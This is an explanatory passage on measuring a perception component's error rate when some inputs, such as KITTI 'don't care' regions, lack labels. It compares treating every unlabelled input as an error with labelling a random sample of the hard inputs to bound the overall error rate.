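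The most cautious remedy is to count every unlabelled input as an error. This needs no new labels and cannot make the component look better than it is. In the example, it gives an error rate of 5.095 per cent. However, a component that is right on 99 per cent of the hard inputs gets the same score as one that is wrong on all of them, so the score cannot help developers choose between them. This method is also hard to apply to KITTI's "don't care" regions, because nobody knows how many objects each region contains.

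Engineers can get a much more useful figure by labelling a random sample of the hard inputs as carefully as possible, using several people, every available sensor and later frames. Suppose they label 300 and find that the component is wrong on 60. Its error rate on hard inputs is 20 per cent, with a margin of about 4.5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. This puts the overall rate between about 0.87 and 1.32 per cent, whereas without the new labels it could be anywhere between 0.095 and 5.095 per cent. The sample has to be random, since engineers who chose the 300 images that looked easiest to settle would repeat the original mistake. Some images may remain unclear even then. If a tenth of the sample does, about 0.5 per cent of all inputs still have no label, and engineers have to widen the range by up to half a percentage point.
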